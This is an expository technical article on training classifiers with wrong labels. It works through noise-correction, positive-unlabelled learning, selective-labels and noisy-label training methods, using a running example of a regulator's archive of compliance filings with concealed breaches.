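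They therefore use an average. Their method selects a group above some minimum size in which as many records as possible have the same recorded label, then counts the labels in that group. For m selected records and k labels, the sampling error is at most √(2 ln(k/δ)/m) with probability 1 − δ. For 800 filings, two labels and 95% confidence, this bound is 9.6 percentage points.

Neither method works well unless near-certain records exist. In the filings example, the high-risk sector is the closest to a group of certain breaches, but a quarter of its filings are compliant. Using it as an anchor in the random version gives an estimate of 27.5% for η₊ instead of 5%, and more filings would not reduce this error. Treating all other filings as certainly compliant gives an estimate of 8.9% for η₋.

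The recorded labels cannot expose the mistake, because several sets of error rates fit them perfectly:

| Assumed η₊ | Assumed η₋ | Implied breach rate in the high-risk sector | Implied breach rate elsewhere | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 72.5% | 8.9% | 14% |
| 5% | 5% | 75% | 4.3% | 10% |
| 27.5% | 8.9% | 100% | 0% | 8% |

The middle row shows the true values, and the last row shows the anchor-point estimates. With only two groups of filings, the anchor-point method always estimates a breach rate of 100% in the group with the higher recorded rate and 0% in the other.

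According to *Dual T* (2020), noisy data cannot identify the noise transition matrix without some knowledge of the true labels. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) calls this the partial identifiability problem and solves it by assuming that anchor points exist. Other methods, such as the one in *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021), replace that assumption with another.

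A poor estimate of T can cancel the benefit of correction. In Patrini and colleagues' film-review test, estimating T from the noisy labels lowered the accuracy of forward correction from 80.9% to 73.0%, still far above the 58.1% without correction. On a 100-category image dataset with heavy label noise, it lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 15.9%, slightly worse than the 17.1% without correction.

### Losses that need no error rates

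Another approach is to choose a loss that tolerates wrong labels in the first place. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if adding it up over all the possible labels gives the same constant C whatever the model predicts. Suppose there are two labels, each label flips with probability η, and a model's expected loss on the true labels is R. Its expected loss on the noisy labels is then

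(1 − η)R + η(C − R) = ηC + (1 − 2η)R

This has the same form as the risk identity for counting mistakes. So for any η below 1/2, the model with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest true loss, and finding it does not require knowing η.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is symmetric, meaning that its losses across the possible labels always add up to the same number. It equals 2 − 2p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If the model predicts an 80% chance of a breach, MAE is 0.4 for the label "breach" and 1.6 for "compliant". A 99% prediction gives 0.02 and 1.98, and both pairs add up to 2. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its two losses add up to 1.83 at 80% and to 4.62 at 99%. It also has no upper limit, so one wrong label can heavily penalise a confident prediction that was correct. When Ghosh and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels on film reviews,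 training with MAE gave an accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 64.7% for cross-entropy.

Training with MAE can be very slow. Cross-entropy weights each record in the training update by 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives to the record's label, so a record whose label the model gave a 1% probability counts 100 times as much as it would under MAE. This is harmful if the label is wrong, but it is also how a model learns unusual cases. Zhang and Sabuncu trained networks on clean images in 100 categories. MAE reached a best accuracy of 38.3% in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% in seven passes.

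Their compromise is generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where q is a setting between 0 and 1. At q = 1 it equals half of MAE, and as q approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy. At q = 0.7, the record with a 1% chance counts about 4 times as much as under MAE, compared with 100 times under cross-entropy. The loss is only approximately symmetric, so its noise guarantee is also approximate.

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) shows that subtracting any loss's average over all the labels makes it exactly symmetric. The subtracted part is the same whichever label is recorded. Applying this to cross-entropy gives the "unhinged" loss, which is the average of the model's raw scores for all labels minus its score for the recorded label. Under mild conditions, this is the only symmetric loss that is also convex, a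 property that makes simple models easier to train. It has no lower limit, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues rescale the scores to keep training stable.

They also combined the unhinged loss with MAE and called the result α-MAE. On images in 100 categories with 40% of labels flipped uniformly, α-MAE reached 65.9% accuracy, against 56.4% for generalised cross-entropy, 47.8% for cross-entropy and 7.3% for MAE. When the flips were between similar categories, α-MAE reached 42.0%, below the 45.5% for cross-entropy. The ranking depends on the training schedule as well as the loss, because α-MAE led by 65.0% to 49.1% on the same task when the size of training steps was reduced on a different schedule.

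Symmetric losses have a weaker guarantee when the two error rates differ. Ghosh and colleagues' proof then requires a model that can reach zero loss on the true labels, which no model based on sector alone can do. If inspectors miss half of all breaches, 62.5% of the high-risk sector's filings are recorded as compliant. MAE is lowest when the model predicts the majority recorded label with certainty, so the model classifies the whole sector as compliant, whereas forward correction with the right rates would have flagged it.

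### When reporters choose the errors

In the deliberate version of the example, 500 of the high-risk sector's breaches are concealed, and the recorded breach rate falls to 5%. A regulator who assumes the same random flips as before would estimate the true rate as (0.05 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0, even though the archive holds 500 correctly labelled breaches. The estimate is zero because random flipping alone would produce 500 false accusations among 10,000 compliant filings.

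Part of the problem is that the regulator assumed errors in both directions, but every error recorded a breach as compliant. An audit of randomly chosen filings would show that about half of all breaches are recorded as compliant and that no compliant filings are recorded as breaches. With these rates, the formula gives 0.05/0.50, or 10%, which is the correct breach rate.

However, the correction now puts the breaches in the wrong places. As before, doubling the recorded rates raises the high-risk sector's rate only to 25%, and it raises the rate elsewhere to 8.7%, twice the true figure. A sector model trained with forward correction and this matrix would still flag nobody. The assumption of class-conditional noise fails because a breach's chance of a false label was 83% inside the sector and zero outside it, so no single matrix can describe both groups.

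The same weakness appears when accidental errors depend on the features. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods estimating a transition matrix did substantially worse on such errors than on uniform ones.

Using separate error rates for each group corrects the example in theory. With η₊ at 83.3% in the high-risk sector and zero elsewhere, the formula gives 0.125/0.167, or 75%, in the sector and leaves the rate elsewhere at 4.3%. But the regulator would need verified records from every group to estimate these error rates. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) notes that, without further assumptions, noisy examples alone cannot identify a matrix of error rates that varies from record to record.

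Even then, the estimate is unstable. An audit of 1,000 filings would include about 80 from the high-risk sector, with 60 breaches, 50 of them concealed. If by chance 48 of the audited breaches were concealed ones, the corrected breach rate for the sector would be 62.5%, and with 53 it would be 107%. The audit's own count of 60 breaches in 80 filings gives a breach rate of 75%, with a standard error of about 5 points. With concealment this heavy, the regulator would do better to use the audit count and ignore the archive's labels for that sector.

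The groups also have to match the pattern of concealment. Suppose the 500 concealed breaches all came from one parent company that filed nothing else. The sector's other 300 filings would include 100 breaches, all correctly labelled. Applying the sector-wide error rates would multiply those filings' recorded breach rate of 33.3% by six, to an impossible 200%, and leave the parent company's breach rate at zero. Giving the company its own error rates would not help, because its labels would be the same if it had no breaches. With all its breaches concealed, its η₊ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

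## Violations recorded as compliance because nobody found them

A company that conceals all its breaches has the same clean record as one that never broke a rule, and so does a company that no inspector has visited. Many of the "compliant" labels in an agency's archive probably mean only that nobody checked for violations.

Treating these labels as missing is more accurate than treating them as wrong. Each recorded breach is then a known positive example, and every other filing is unlabelled and could be a breach or compliant. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled (PU) learning.

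### Dividing by the share of breaches found

The basic result comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They had a database of proteins known to have a certain function, but no list of proteins known to lack it. Translated to regulation, their assumptions are that every breach on file is real, and that every real breach has the same chance of being on file, whatever its features. This chance is the label frequency, c = P(found | breach).

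A filing is on file as a breach only if it is a breach and somebody found it. Therefore

P(on file as a breach | features) = P(breach | features) × c

and dividing by c gives the true probability. A regulator can train an ordinary model that treats every unlabelled filing as compliant, then divide its predictions by c. This is the earlier correction for known error rates with η₋ = 0 and η₊ = 1 − c. A regulator who only wants to rank filings doesn't need to know c, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged.

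In the deliberate version of the filings example, 500 of the 1,000 breaches are on file, so c is 0.5.

| | Recorded breach rate | Recorded rate divided by 0.5 | True breach rate | Share of breaches on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk sector | 12.5% | 25% | 75% | 17% |
| All other filings | 4.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 100% |

The same doubling as before places 100 of the 500 hidden breaches in the sector and 400 elsewhere, when all of them are in the sector. The sector still ranks first, but it would have ranked below the rest if reporters had concealed 566 of its breaches instead of 500.

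Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, call the assumption that every breach is equally likely to be discovered strong and usually unrealistic. A weaker assumption lets the chance of discovery depend on the features, for instance because breaches that resemble compliant filings are harder to spot. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) calls this chance the propensity score. Dividing by it is equivalent to using separate error rates for each group, and the regulator would again need verified records to estimate those rates.

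Other methods correct the training loss instead of the predictions. They first compute the average loss as if every filing were compliant, which penalises the model for recognising breaches. The breaches on file show how large that penalty is, so the methods subtract it. With π as the true breach rate, the estimated loss is

π × (loss on found breaches, labelled "breach") + (loss on all filings, labelled "compliant") − π × (loss on found breaches, labelled "compliant")

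The last two terms together estimate the loss on compliant filings. That loss cannot be negative, but a neural network can push the estimate far below zero, so later versions stop it at zero. Zavitsanos and Paliouras add a loss that gives more weight to hard cases, and apply the method to misstated company accounts. These methods use found breaches to represent hidden ones. In the example, 80% of the found breaches are outside the high-risk sector, but all the hidden ones are inside it.

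### Estimating the share found

The archive alone is not enough to determine c, the chance that a breach is discovered. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that a shortage of labels can mean few positives or poor detection. The 500 breaches on file are consistent with 500 actual breaches, all found, or with 5,000 breaches that each had a 10% chance of discovery.

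Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the uncorrected model's predictions over known positives that it did not train on. This works if the features identify those positives with certainty, because then only imperfect detection can keep the predictions below 100%. On artificial data with a true c of 0.2, they got 0.193 from 20 labelled examples. In the filings example, the sector alone never identifies a breach with certainty, so the estimator gives about 6% instead of 50%. Dividing by 6% would give the sector a breach rate above 200%.

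*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates c using an outside event, the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the scandal at its client Enron. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US firms in 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched their accounts for the next scandal.

Dyck and colleagues looked at frauds that began before this scrutiny. They assumed that Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other firms and that the scrutiny exposed all of the clients' fraud. Under these assumptions, c is the rate of fraud exposed at other firms divided by the rate exposed at former Andersen clients. Their best estimate of c is 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), which implies that about 10% of large listed firms commit securities fraud in an average year.

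Dyck and colleagues compared clients on eight measures of fraud and manipulation from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's were worse, which is consistent with the first assumption despite Andersen's reputation. The second assumption is probably too generous. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true c is lower. The estimate of c also depends on what counts as fraud, ranging from 29% for securities fraud detected by auditors to 52% for cases in the SEC's enforcement releases. These are averages, so they don't show whether some kinds of firm escape detection more often than others.

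### Outcomes known only for the inspected

An agency that logs its inspections also knows which firms it inspected and found compliant. PU learning discards this information by putting those firms in the same unlabelled pool as firms nobody visited. But using only the inspected firms causes a different problem, because the agency did not choose them at random.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed another crime if released.

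Suppose the 100 breaches on file in the high-risk sector came from 120 inspections prompted by tips, and nobody inspected the sector's other 680 filings. The breach rate among inspected filings is 83%, which is too high for the whole sector. Counting the uninspected filings as compliant gives 12.5%, which is far too low. Without further assumptions, the sector's rate could be anywhere from 12.5%, if all 680 are compliant, to 97.5%, if all are breaches.

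Better modelling does not necessarily narrow this range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who know things that the data do not record, such as an inspector with a tip. It obtains a single answer only by assuming that selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of selection. The first assumption fails if tips help predict violations. The alternative is to collect more outcomes, which *Hidden Tails* (2026) also recommends for narrowing such a range. Here each further inspection narrows it by an eighth of a percentage point.

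### How inspections feed the next model

The problem can grow when each year's inspections supply the training data for the next year's model. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved this for a simple case with one police officer and two areas. Each day the officer chooses an area at random, with probability proportional to the number of crimes recorded there so far. If the officer finds a crime, that area's count goes up by one.

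Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% of the time in the second. An officer who divided visits in proportion to crime would go to the second area on about 52% of days. Ensign and colleagues prove that the second area's share of visits instead approaches 100%. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the split settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting counts, so the officer never learns that the rates are equal.

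This happens because the number of recorded crimes depends on where the officer goes as well as where crime happens. An area that gets 90% of the visits will have nine times as many recorded crimes as one that gets 10%, even if their crime rates are the same. An agency that wants the most violations per visit might be happy to favour the 11% area, but its records would then show nearly all the crime in one of two almost identical places.

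Ensign and colleagues also ran a simulation with drug-crime data from Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with counts of 609 and 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of the police visits, but its share converged to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

Reports from residents reduce the error because they arrive whether or not an officer visits. When these reports get the same weight as the officer's discoveries, the formula in the paper puts the first area's share at about 60%. The remaining error is small, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Complaints from workers or patients could help a regulator in the same way. A firm's own filings are less suitable because the firm may understate its violations.

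The proposed fix discards some of the crimes discovered in heavily visited areas. If officers go to an area 90% of the time, the agency drops 90% of the crimes they discover there. In the simulations, visits then settled around the correct split. Weighting each discovery by the inverse of the visit rate has the same purpose, and a regulator that logs its inspections could do this easily.

Neither repair works for firms with no chance of inspection. Suppose again that one parent company owns all the firms behind the 500 concealed breaches. The firms' scores are near zero, so no inspector visits them and there are no discovered breaches to reweight.

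### A fraud model trained on the frauds that came to light

Models of financial fraud also have to learn from the cases somebody caught. Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, trained one on company accounts, using SEC enforcement releases as the labels. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, reports that the dataset had 146,045 sets of annual accounts from 1991 to 2014, and that the releases covered 964 of them, or 0.7%, in 413 separate cases.

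The model combined many decision trees and used 28 raw figures from firms' accounts, such as inventories and debt. For each year from 2003 to 2008, Bao and colleagues trained the model on earlier years, flagged the 1% of firms with the highest scores, and counted how many had an enforcement release for that year.

Bao et al. (2020) ended their main test in 2008 because the authorities pursued less accounting fraud from about 2009, so later frauds were more likely to have gone undetected. They also left a two-year gap between the training and test years, since frauds take about two years on average to become public. This gap may be too short. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, notes that an earlier draft of their paper put the average delay between a fraud and its enforcement release at five years. Some training labels therefore came from releases the SEC had not yet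 issued at the time of the supposed prediction.

If a fraud lasts several years, it can appear in both the training and test data, and a flexible model can then score well by recognising the firm. Bao and colleagues said they dealt with this by relabelling the training years of such frauds as honest. They acknowledged that this could introduce errors into the training data, since those years were known to be fraudulent.

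The published model caught 16 frauds, compared with nine for an older weighted-score model. Walker found that 17 of the 413 cases had two identifiers each, because a year of data was missing in the middle. The program therefore treated the two halves as different frauds and did not relabel the earlier years. Delphi's fraud, which ran from 2000 to 2004, was one example. Ten of the 16 successes came from these 17 cases. When Walker restored the original identifiers, the model caught nine frauds, and the share of flagged firms with a release fell from 4.5% to 2.5%, compared with 2.63% for the older model.

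Bao and colleagues first replied, in *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* (2021), that the issue did not change their conclusions. In 2022 they published an erratum that attributed the problem to a coding error. Gow sets its figures beside the original ones:

| Main test, 2003–2008 | Original paper | Erratum |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, the chance that a random fraud scores above a random non-fraud | 0.725 | 0.7228 |
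| NDCG, which rewards putting frauds near the top of the list | 0.049 | 0.0237 |
| Frauds caught, new model and older model | 16 and 9 | 10 and 8 |

The new model's AUC hardly changed and stayed 7.7% above the older model's, but its NDCG fell by half, to 13.2% below the older model's. *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (Walker, 2021) points out that Bao and colleagues had themselves called NDCG more useful to regulators. The erratum emphasises that the new model still had the higher NDCG in 2003–2005, though the original paper's main test ran to 2008.

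The dispute led to a misconduct inquiry by the journal. Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, reports that the reviewers did not consider misconduct definitively established and that the editors closed the case. Klein edits the journal that published Walker's critiques and considers the inquiry inadequate.

Even the corrected 2.5% is hard to interpret, because some of the flagged firms without a release may have committed frauds that nobody caught. If every fraud had the 52% chance of a release that Dyck and colleagues estimate, the true share would be about 4.8%. But that figure may be too high, because a model trained on caught frauds is probably best at finding more frauds like them. The SEC also doesn't issue a release for every known fraud, and Gow found none directed at Enron itself.

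### Inspections chosen by lot

A random audit sample avoids these problems because chance alone decides which outcomes become known. Suppose the agency gives each of the 680 uninspected filings in the high-risk sector a 10% chance of inspection, and about 68 inspections find about 50 breaches. Each breach found represents ten, so the agency would estimate 500 breaches among these filings, with a standard error of roughly 35. Its earlier inspections would therefore have found only 100 of about 600 breaches, or 17%.

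*PinSieve* (2026) describes the same calculation in a system that screens online content. The system passes some items automatically, and auditors check a sample of those, selecting each item with a known probability. Each violation they find counts as one divided by its probability of being checked. The probabilities can differ between items, so an agency could inspect risky firms more often, but every firm needs some chance of inspection.

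Random inspections outside the sector would find no hidden breaches, so the agency would also learn that a single value of c is wrong. More inspections based on tips couldn't establish this, because they provide little information about firms that nobody suspected. A random sample would also reach the parent company whose score is near zero. If that company made 500 of the 10,000 filings, 200 random inspections across the whole archive would include about ten of its filings, all of them breaches. The Andersen study relied on a similar element of chance, since firms came under scrutiny because of their auditor and not their own accounts.

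Only about one in 19 filings with no recorded breach actually involves one, so most random inspections would find nothing. They would also miss any breach that inspectors fail to recognise. If inspectors overlook a third of the breaches they encounter, the sample would give an estimate of about 333 hidden breaches instead of 500.

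## Training methods that sort clean labels from wrong ones

Machine-learning researchers have also looked for ways to pick out wrong labels without inspecting anyone. Most of these methods rely on a neural network's tendency to fit the correct labels in its training data before the wrong ones.

### Wrong labels are learned late

A network can lower its loss on thousands of records at once by fitting a pattern they share. A wrong label contradicts the pattern, so the network can fit it only by memorising that one record, which usually happens later. Researchers call this order the memorisation effect. Until the network memorises the record, the wrong label has a high loss.

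Osband (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, randomly flipped 30% of the training labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tracked the probability that the network gave to the false label on each mislabelled image. The average probability fell early in training, then rose until the end as the network memorised the false labels.

In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) found the same late rise on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs of ten kinds of object. They put false labels on the quarter of the images that most strongly influenced a trial network's weights. Most of these images were hard to classify. By the end of training, a new network predicted the false label for 94% of the mislabelled images, and its accuracy on correctly labelled test images had fallen from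 a peak of 81.6% to 74.9%.

Stopping training at the best point would have avoided most of this damage, but Horváth and colleagues found that point using the correctly labelled test set, and a regulator without verified records has no such set.

### The older methods

Small-loss selection uses the memorisation effect to filter training records. The network first trains on all the records for a few passes. After that, the algorithm computes the loss of every record in each batch, the small group of records used for one training step. It discards a fixed share with the highest losses and updates the network on the rest.

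A single network can reinforce its own mistakes this way. If the algorithm discards a record with a correct label, the network doesn't train on it, so the loss on that record stays high and the algorithm discards it again. Co-teaching, introduced in 2018, trains two networks with different random starting weights. Each network's losses determine which records the other trains on, so an error in one may not carry over to the other. Sheng, Sun and colleagues note in *CA2C* that the networks differ only in their starting weights and become more alike as training continues, which weakens this protection.

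Choosing the share to discard also requires an estimate of the noise rate. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* that even a correct estimate does not fit every batch. With 5% noise, a batch of 128 filings contains about six wrong labels on average, but it could easily contain anywhere from two to eleven.

DivideMix (2020) estimates the split from the losses. Before each pass through the data, it computes the loss of every record and fits two bell curves to the results, one for low losses and one for high losses. The probability that a record's label is clean is then

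P(clean) = w₁f₁ / (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂)

w₁ and w₂ are the shares of records that belong to the low and high curves, and f₁ and f₂ are the heights of those curves at the record's loss. If 90% of records belong to the low curve, but the high curve is 20 times as tall at this loss, the probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 2), or 31%.

DivideMix trains two networks, each of which sorts the data for the other. It removes the labels from records with a low probability of being correctly labelled but keeps the records in the training set. The networks predict new labels for these records and train on those predictions, a technique called semi-supervised learning. DivideMix therefore still uses the features of records that small-loss selection would throw away.

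Early-learning regularisation, also from 2020, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each record and adds a penalty to the loss when the current prediction moves away from that average. It doesn't sort the records. If the average gives a filing a 90% chance of being compliant but its label is "breach", the penalty counteracts the label's pull towards "breach". The penalty helps only if the early predictions were right.

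### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to rely less on a known noise rate or on a single record's loss. After a warm-up on the recorded labels, CA2C stops training on them directly. One of its two networks then trains on a shortlist of likely labels for each record, while the other trains on labels the record probably does not have. Each network's predictions are used to make the other's lists.

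Sheng and colleagues got the best results with a shortlist of two labels out of 100. A regulator whose only labels are "breach" and "compliant" could not use that setting, because every shortlist would contain both. Cutting the list to one label would replace the recorded label with a prediction.

Sun and colleagues compare the recorded label with the network's prediction for the record and for its nearest neighbours. They also set a separate threshold for each class, which could help when one class is rare, as breaches are.

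In *Directional Label Diffusion Model for Learning from Noisy Labels*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues warn that neighbouring records often share an error when the label noise depends on the features. They train a model to generate each label from the features in several steps, starting from a random guess. They prepare the model's training labels by comparing each record's neighbours in two altered versions of the data.

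Other methods leave every record and label in place. *NCSAM* (Xu, Deng and Pang, 2026) starts from an optimiser that looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. Wrong labels misdirect that search, so the method estimates the resulting error by temporarily flipping some labels, then subtracts it. Osband changes the loss so that, near the end of training, records the network cannot fit in the time left have less influence on it. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, this improved accuracy over cross-entropy by 3.3 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, and by 7.3 points with 50% flipped.

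### Results on images

Sheng and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, after deliberately corrupting its labels. They also used Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web, about 20% of which are mislabelled.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-100, 20% random flips | CIFAR-100, 80% random flips | CIFAR-100, 40% flips to similar classes | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
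| Ordinary training | 35.1% | 4.4% | 27.3% | 84.5% |
| Co-teaching | 43.7% | 15.2% | 28.4% | 61.9% |
| DivideMix | 57.8% | 29.0% | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| CA2C | 68.6% | 41.0% | 65.6% | 86.8% |

The methods bring large gains on artificial noise, but on Food-101N the best one added only 2.3 points, and co-teaching did far worse than ordinary training. One reason may be that the Food-101N network had already been trained on ImageNet, whereas the CIFAR-100 network was small. Co-teaching did help on three other sets of web photographs, of aircraft, birds and cars, raising average accuracy from 61.9% to 80.4%. Sheng and colleagues took most of the competing methods' figures from earlier papers, so small differences may not mean much.

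Label noise is instance-dependent when the error rate varies with the features. Hou and colleagues report a 6% to 21% improvement in accuracy over earlier methods for this kind of noise on CIFAR-100. Horváth and colleagues also created instance-dependent noise by putting false labels on hard images. DivideMix reached 84.8% accuracy when trained with those labels, about ten points above ordinary training.

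Human errors are closer to what an inspector might produce. In CIFAR-10N, three people labelled each CIFAR-10 image. The majority answer was wrong for 9% of images, and at least one answer was wrong for 40%. Horváth and colleagues trained networks on the majority answers and on a version that used a wrong answer wherever someone had given one. With 9% noise, ordinary training reached 88.7% accuracy and their method reached 89.2%, so a regulator with careful inspectors might gain very little from the method. With 40% noise, ordinary training reached 63.7% and their method reached 76.1%, but ordinary training would have reached 77.0% if stopped at its best point.

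### Why training on the hardest records fails

Small-loss selection throws out hard records, but developers who want to save computing time often keep those and drop the easy ones, because a network gains little from more examples that it already classifies correctly. A regulator might similarly retrain its model on the filings where the model made the largest errors.

Horváth and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random, then scored each image's difficulty by the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the recorded label. Training on the hardest quarter of the images gave an accuracy of 27.5%, compared with 81.8% for a random quarter. With no flipped labels, the accuracies were 83.6% and 87.8%. The 5,000 wrong labels would make up 40% of the hardest quarter if they all ranked as harder than every correct one.

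They also proved when such a selection must be no cleaner than a random one. Let A be the chance that a random wrong label scores higher than a random correct one. Suppose a share ε of all labels is wrong, the developer keeps the top-scoring share α, and the wrong labels among those kept make up a share c of the whole dataset. Every correct record that the developer keeps outranks every wrong one left out. These pairs cannot outnumber all the pairs in which a correct record outranks a wrong one, so

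(α − c)(ε − c) ≤ (1 − A)ε(1 − ε)

A random selection would have c = αε, which makes the left side α(1 − α)ε(1 − ε). If 1 − A is no more than α(1 − α), then c must be at least αε, whatever the noise rate. For a developer who keeps a quarter of the records, this condition holds once A reaches 0.8125. In the test with false labels on hard images, A was 0.93 for one network's loss and 0.98 for the average of three. In the quarters they selected, 77% and 87% of the labels were wrong, compared with 25% for a random choice.

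### Scoring records by how much their rank varies

Horváth and colleagues propose looking for records that are hard for some networks and easy for others. They briefly train three small networks on the noisy data and rank every record by its loss in each, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. A record with a wrong label should rank near 1 in all three. The rank of a correctly labelled borderline image should vary, because small differences between the networks change which side of the decision boundary it falls on.

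They calculate two scores from these ranks. Rank variance is the variance of a record's three ranks. Total rank variance is m(1 − m), where m is the average rank, so it is highest for records of middling difficulty. Some invented ranks show how the scores behave:

| Record | Ranks | Rank variance | Total rank variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, hard for all three networks | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.0001 | 0.038 |
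| Wrong label, easier for one network | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.139 |
| Correct label, borderline image | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.060 | 0.250 |
| Correct label, easy image | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.048 |

The cut-offs that kept the top quarter of CIFAR-10 were about 0.02 for rank variance and 0.24 for total rank variance. The wrong label in the second row passes the first cut-off but not the second, which is why total rank variance selects cleaner data. Using ranks is essential because a record's losses can vary a lot, such as 8, 10 and 12, even if it is the hardest record for all three networks. When Horváth and colleagues used the variance of the losses instead, 53% of the selected labels were wrong, compared with 7% for rank variance.

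With 10% random label noise, training on the quarter of the images with the highest total rank variance gave 87.1% accuracy, more than five points above training on a random quarter. With 25% of the labels wrong, all on hard images, it gave 85.9%, compared with 74.7% for a random quarter. An older method, which keeps the images the networks fit most confidently, selected almost no wrong labels in the second test but reached only 79.7% because most of the images it kept were easy.

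Rank variance can also set how often the network trains on each record. Records with a low score appear up to 11 times less often, but with up to 11 times the weight, so the average update doesn't change. In the test with false labels on hard images, the network ended up fitting 15% of the wrong labels instead of 94%, and its accuracy rose from 74.9% to 84.5%. This nearly matched DivideMix, which took 4.8 times as long to train. Horváth and colleagues hypothesise that memorisation depends on how often a network trains on a record.

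The method requires wrong labels to be harder to fit than correct ones. A wrong label must have a higher loss than a correct one in at least three quarters of pairs after brief training. The labels must also be selected before the networks memorise the errors. In one run with eight ranking networks, 10% of the labels selected by rank variance were wrong after 20 passes through the data. After 100 passes, 32% were wrong, which is worse than random selection.

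Total rank variance did worse with 40% human noise, reaching 66.8% compared with 76.9% for the older method that keeps confidently fitted records. On food photographs with ambiguous labels, neither rank score clearly beat random selection. Filings near the line between breach and compliance may be similarly ambiguous.

Horváth and colleagues assumed an adversary who wanted to lower the model's accuracy and could change any labels, up to half of the dataset. The adversary knew the training data and had a stand-in model, but didn't know the networks that would rank the records. They tried one simple evasion, putting false labels on the images whose predictions fluctuated most during training, and total rank variance still did better than random selection (83.8% against 71.0%). They did not test an adversary who knows the ranking networks or designs errors around how such networks train. A reporter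 also has a different aim from this adversary, because the reporter wants to hide particular breaches.

### From photographs to filings

All of these results come from images, and wrong labels are probably harder to spot in filings. A photograph of a frog clearly doesn't match the label "truck", but a breach may leave no trace in a filing's features. The classes in CIFAR-10 are also equally common. When breaches are rare, a correct breach label can have a high loss simply because it is unusual.

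The 10,000 filings illustrate the problem. Suppose the monitoring model sees only the sector and has learned the recorded breach rate in each group. The loss on each label is then as follows:

| Recorded label | Random version: filings (wrong labels) | Random version: loss | Deliberate version: filings (wrong labels) | Deliberate version: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Breach", outside the high-risk sector | 820 (440) | 2.42 | 400 (0) | 3.14 |
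| "Breach", high-risk sector | 580 (10) | 0.32 | 100 (0) | 2.08 |
| "Compliant", high-risk sector | 220 (30) | 1.29 | 700 (500) | 0.13 |
| "Compliant", outside the high-risk sector | 8,380 (20) | 0.09 | 8,800 (0) | 0.04 |

In the random version, a regulator who knows that 5% of the labels are wrong would discard the 500 filings with the highest losses. All of them would come from the first row, and about 268 would be mislabelled. The other 232 would be correctly labelled breaches, about a quarter of all those in the archive. More informative features would improve this result, but a regulator is unlikely to separate wrong labels as cleanly as researchers do on photographs.

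### When the false label is the easy one

In the deliberate version, the same rule discards all 500 truthful breach labels and keeps all 500 false "compliant" labels, so every remaining filing is labelled "compliant". In the high-risk sector, seven of every eight filings are labelled "compliant", so a truthful breach label is the exception and has the higher loss.

The more complex methods fail in similar ways. DivideMix would find two well-separated groups of losses, remove the labels from the 500 recorded breaches, and relabel them as compliant. Co-teaching would train both networks on the same mislabelled majority. Early-learning regularisation would keep the model close to its early predictions of "compliant".

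Selecting filings by total rank variance would yield a quarter of the archive, with no wrong labels but also no breaches. The filings of medium difficulty are all compliant and from outside the sector.

Horváth and colleagues propose a check that would not reveal the problem. It estimates the noise rate by counting the records whose label every ranking network gives a probability below one half. On CIFAR-10 with 25% wrong labels, it flagged 23% of the images, and 88% of those were mislabelled. On these filings it would flag 5%, exactly the true noise rate, but every flagged label would be truthful.

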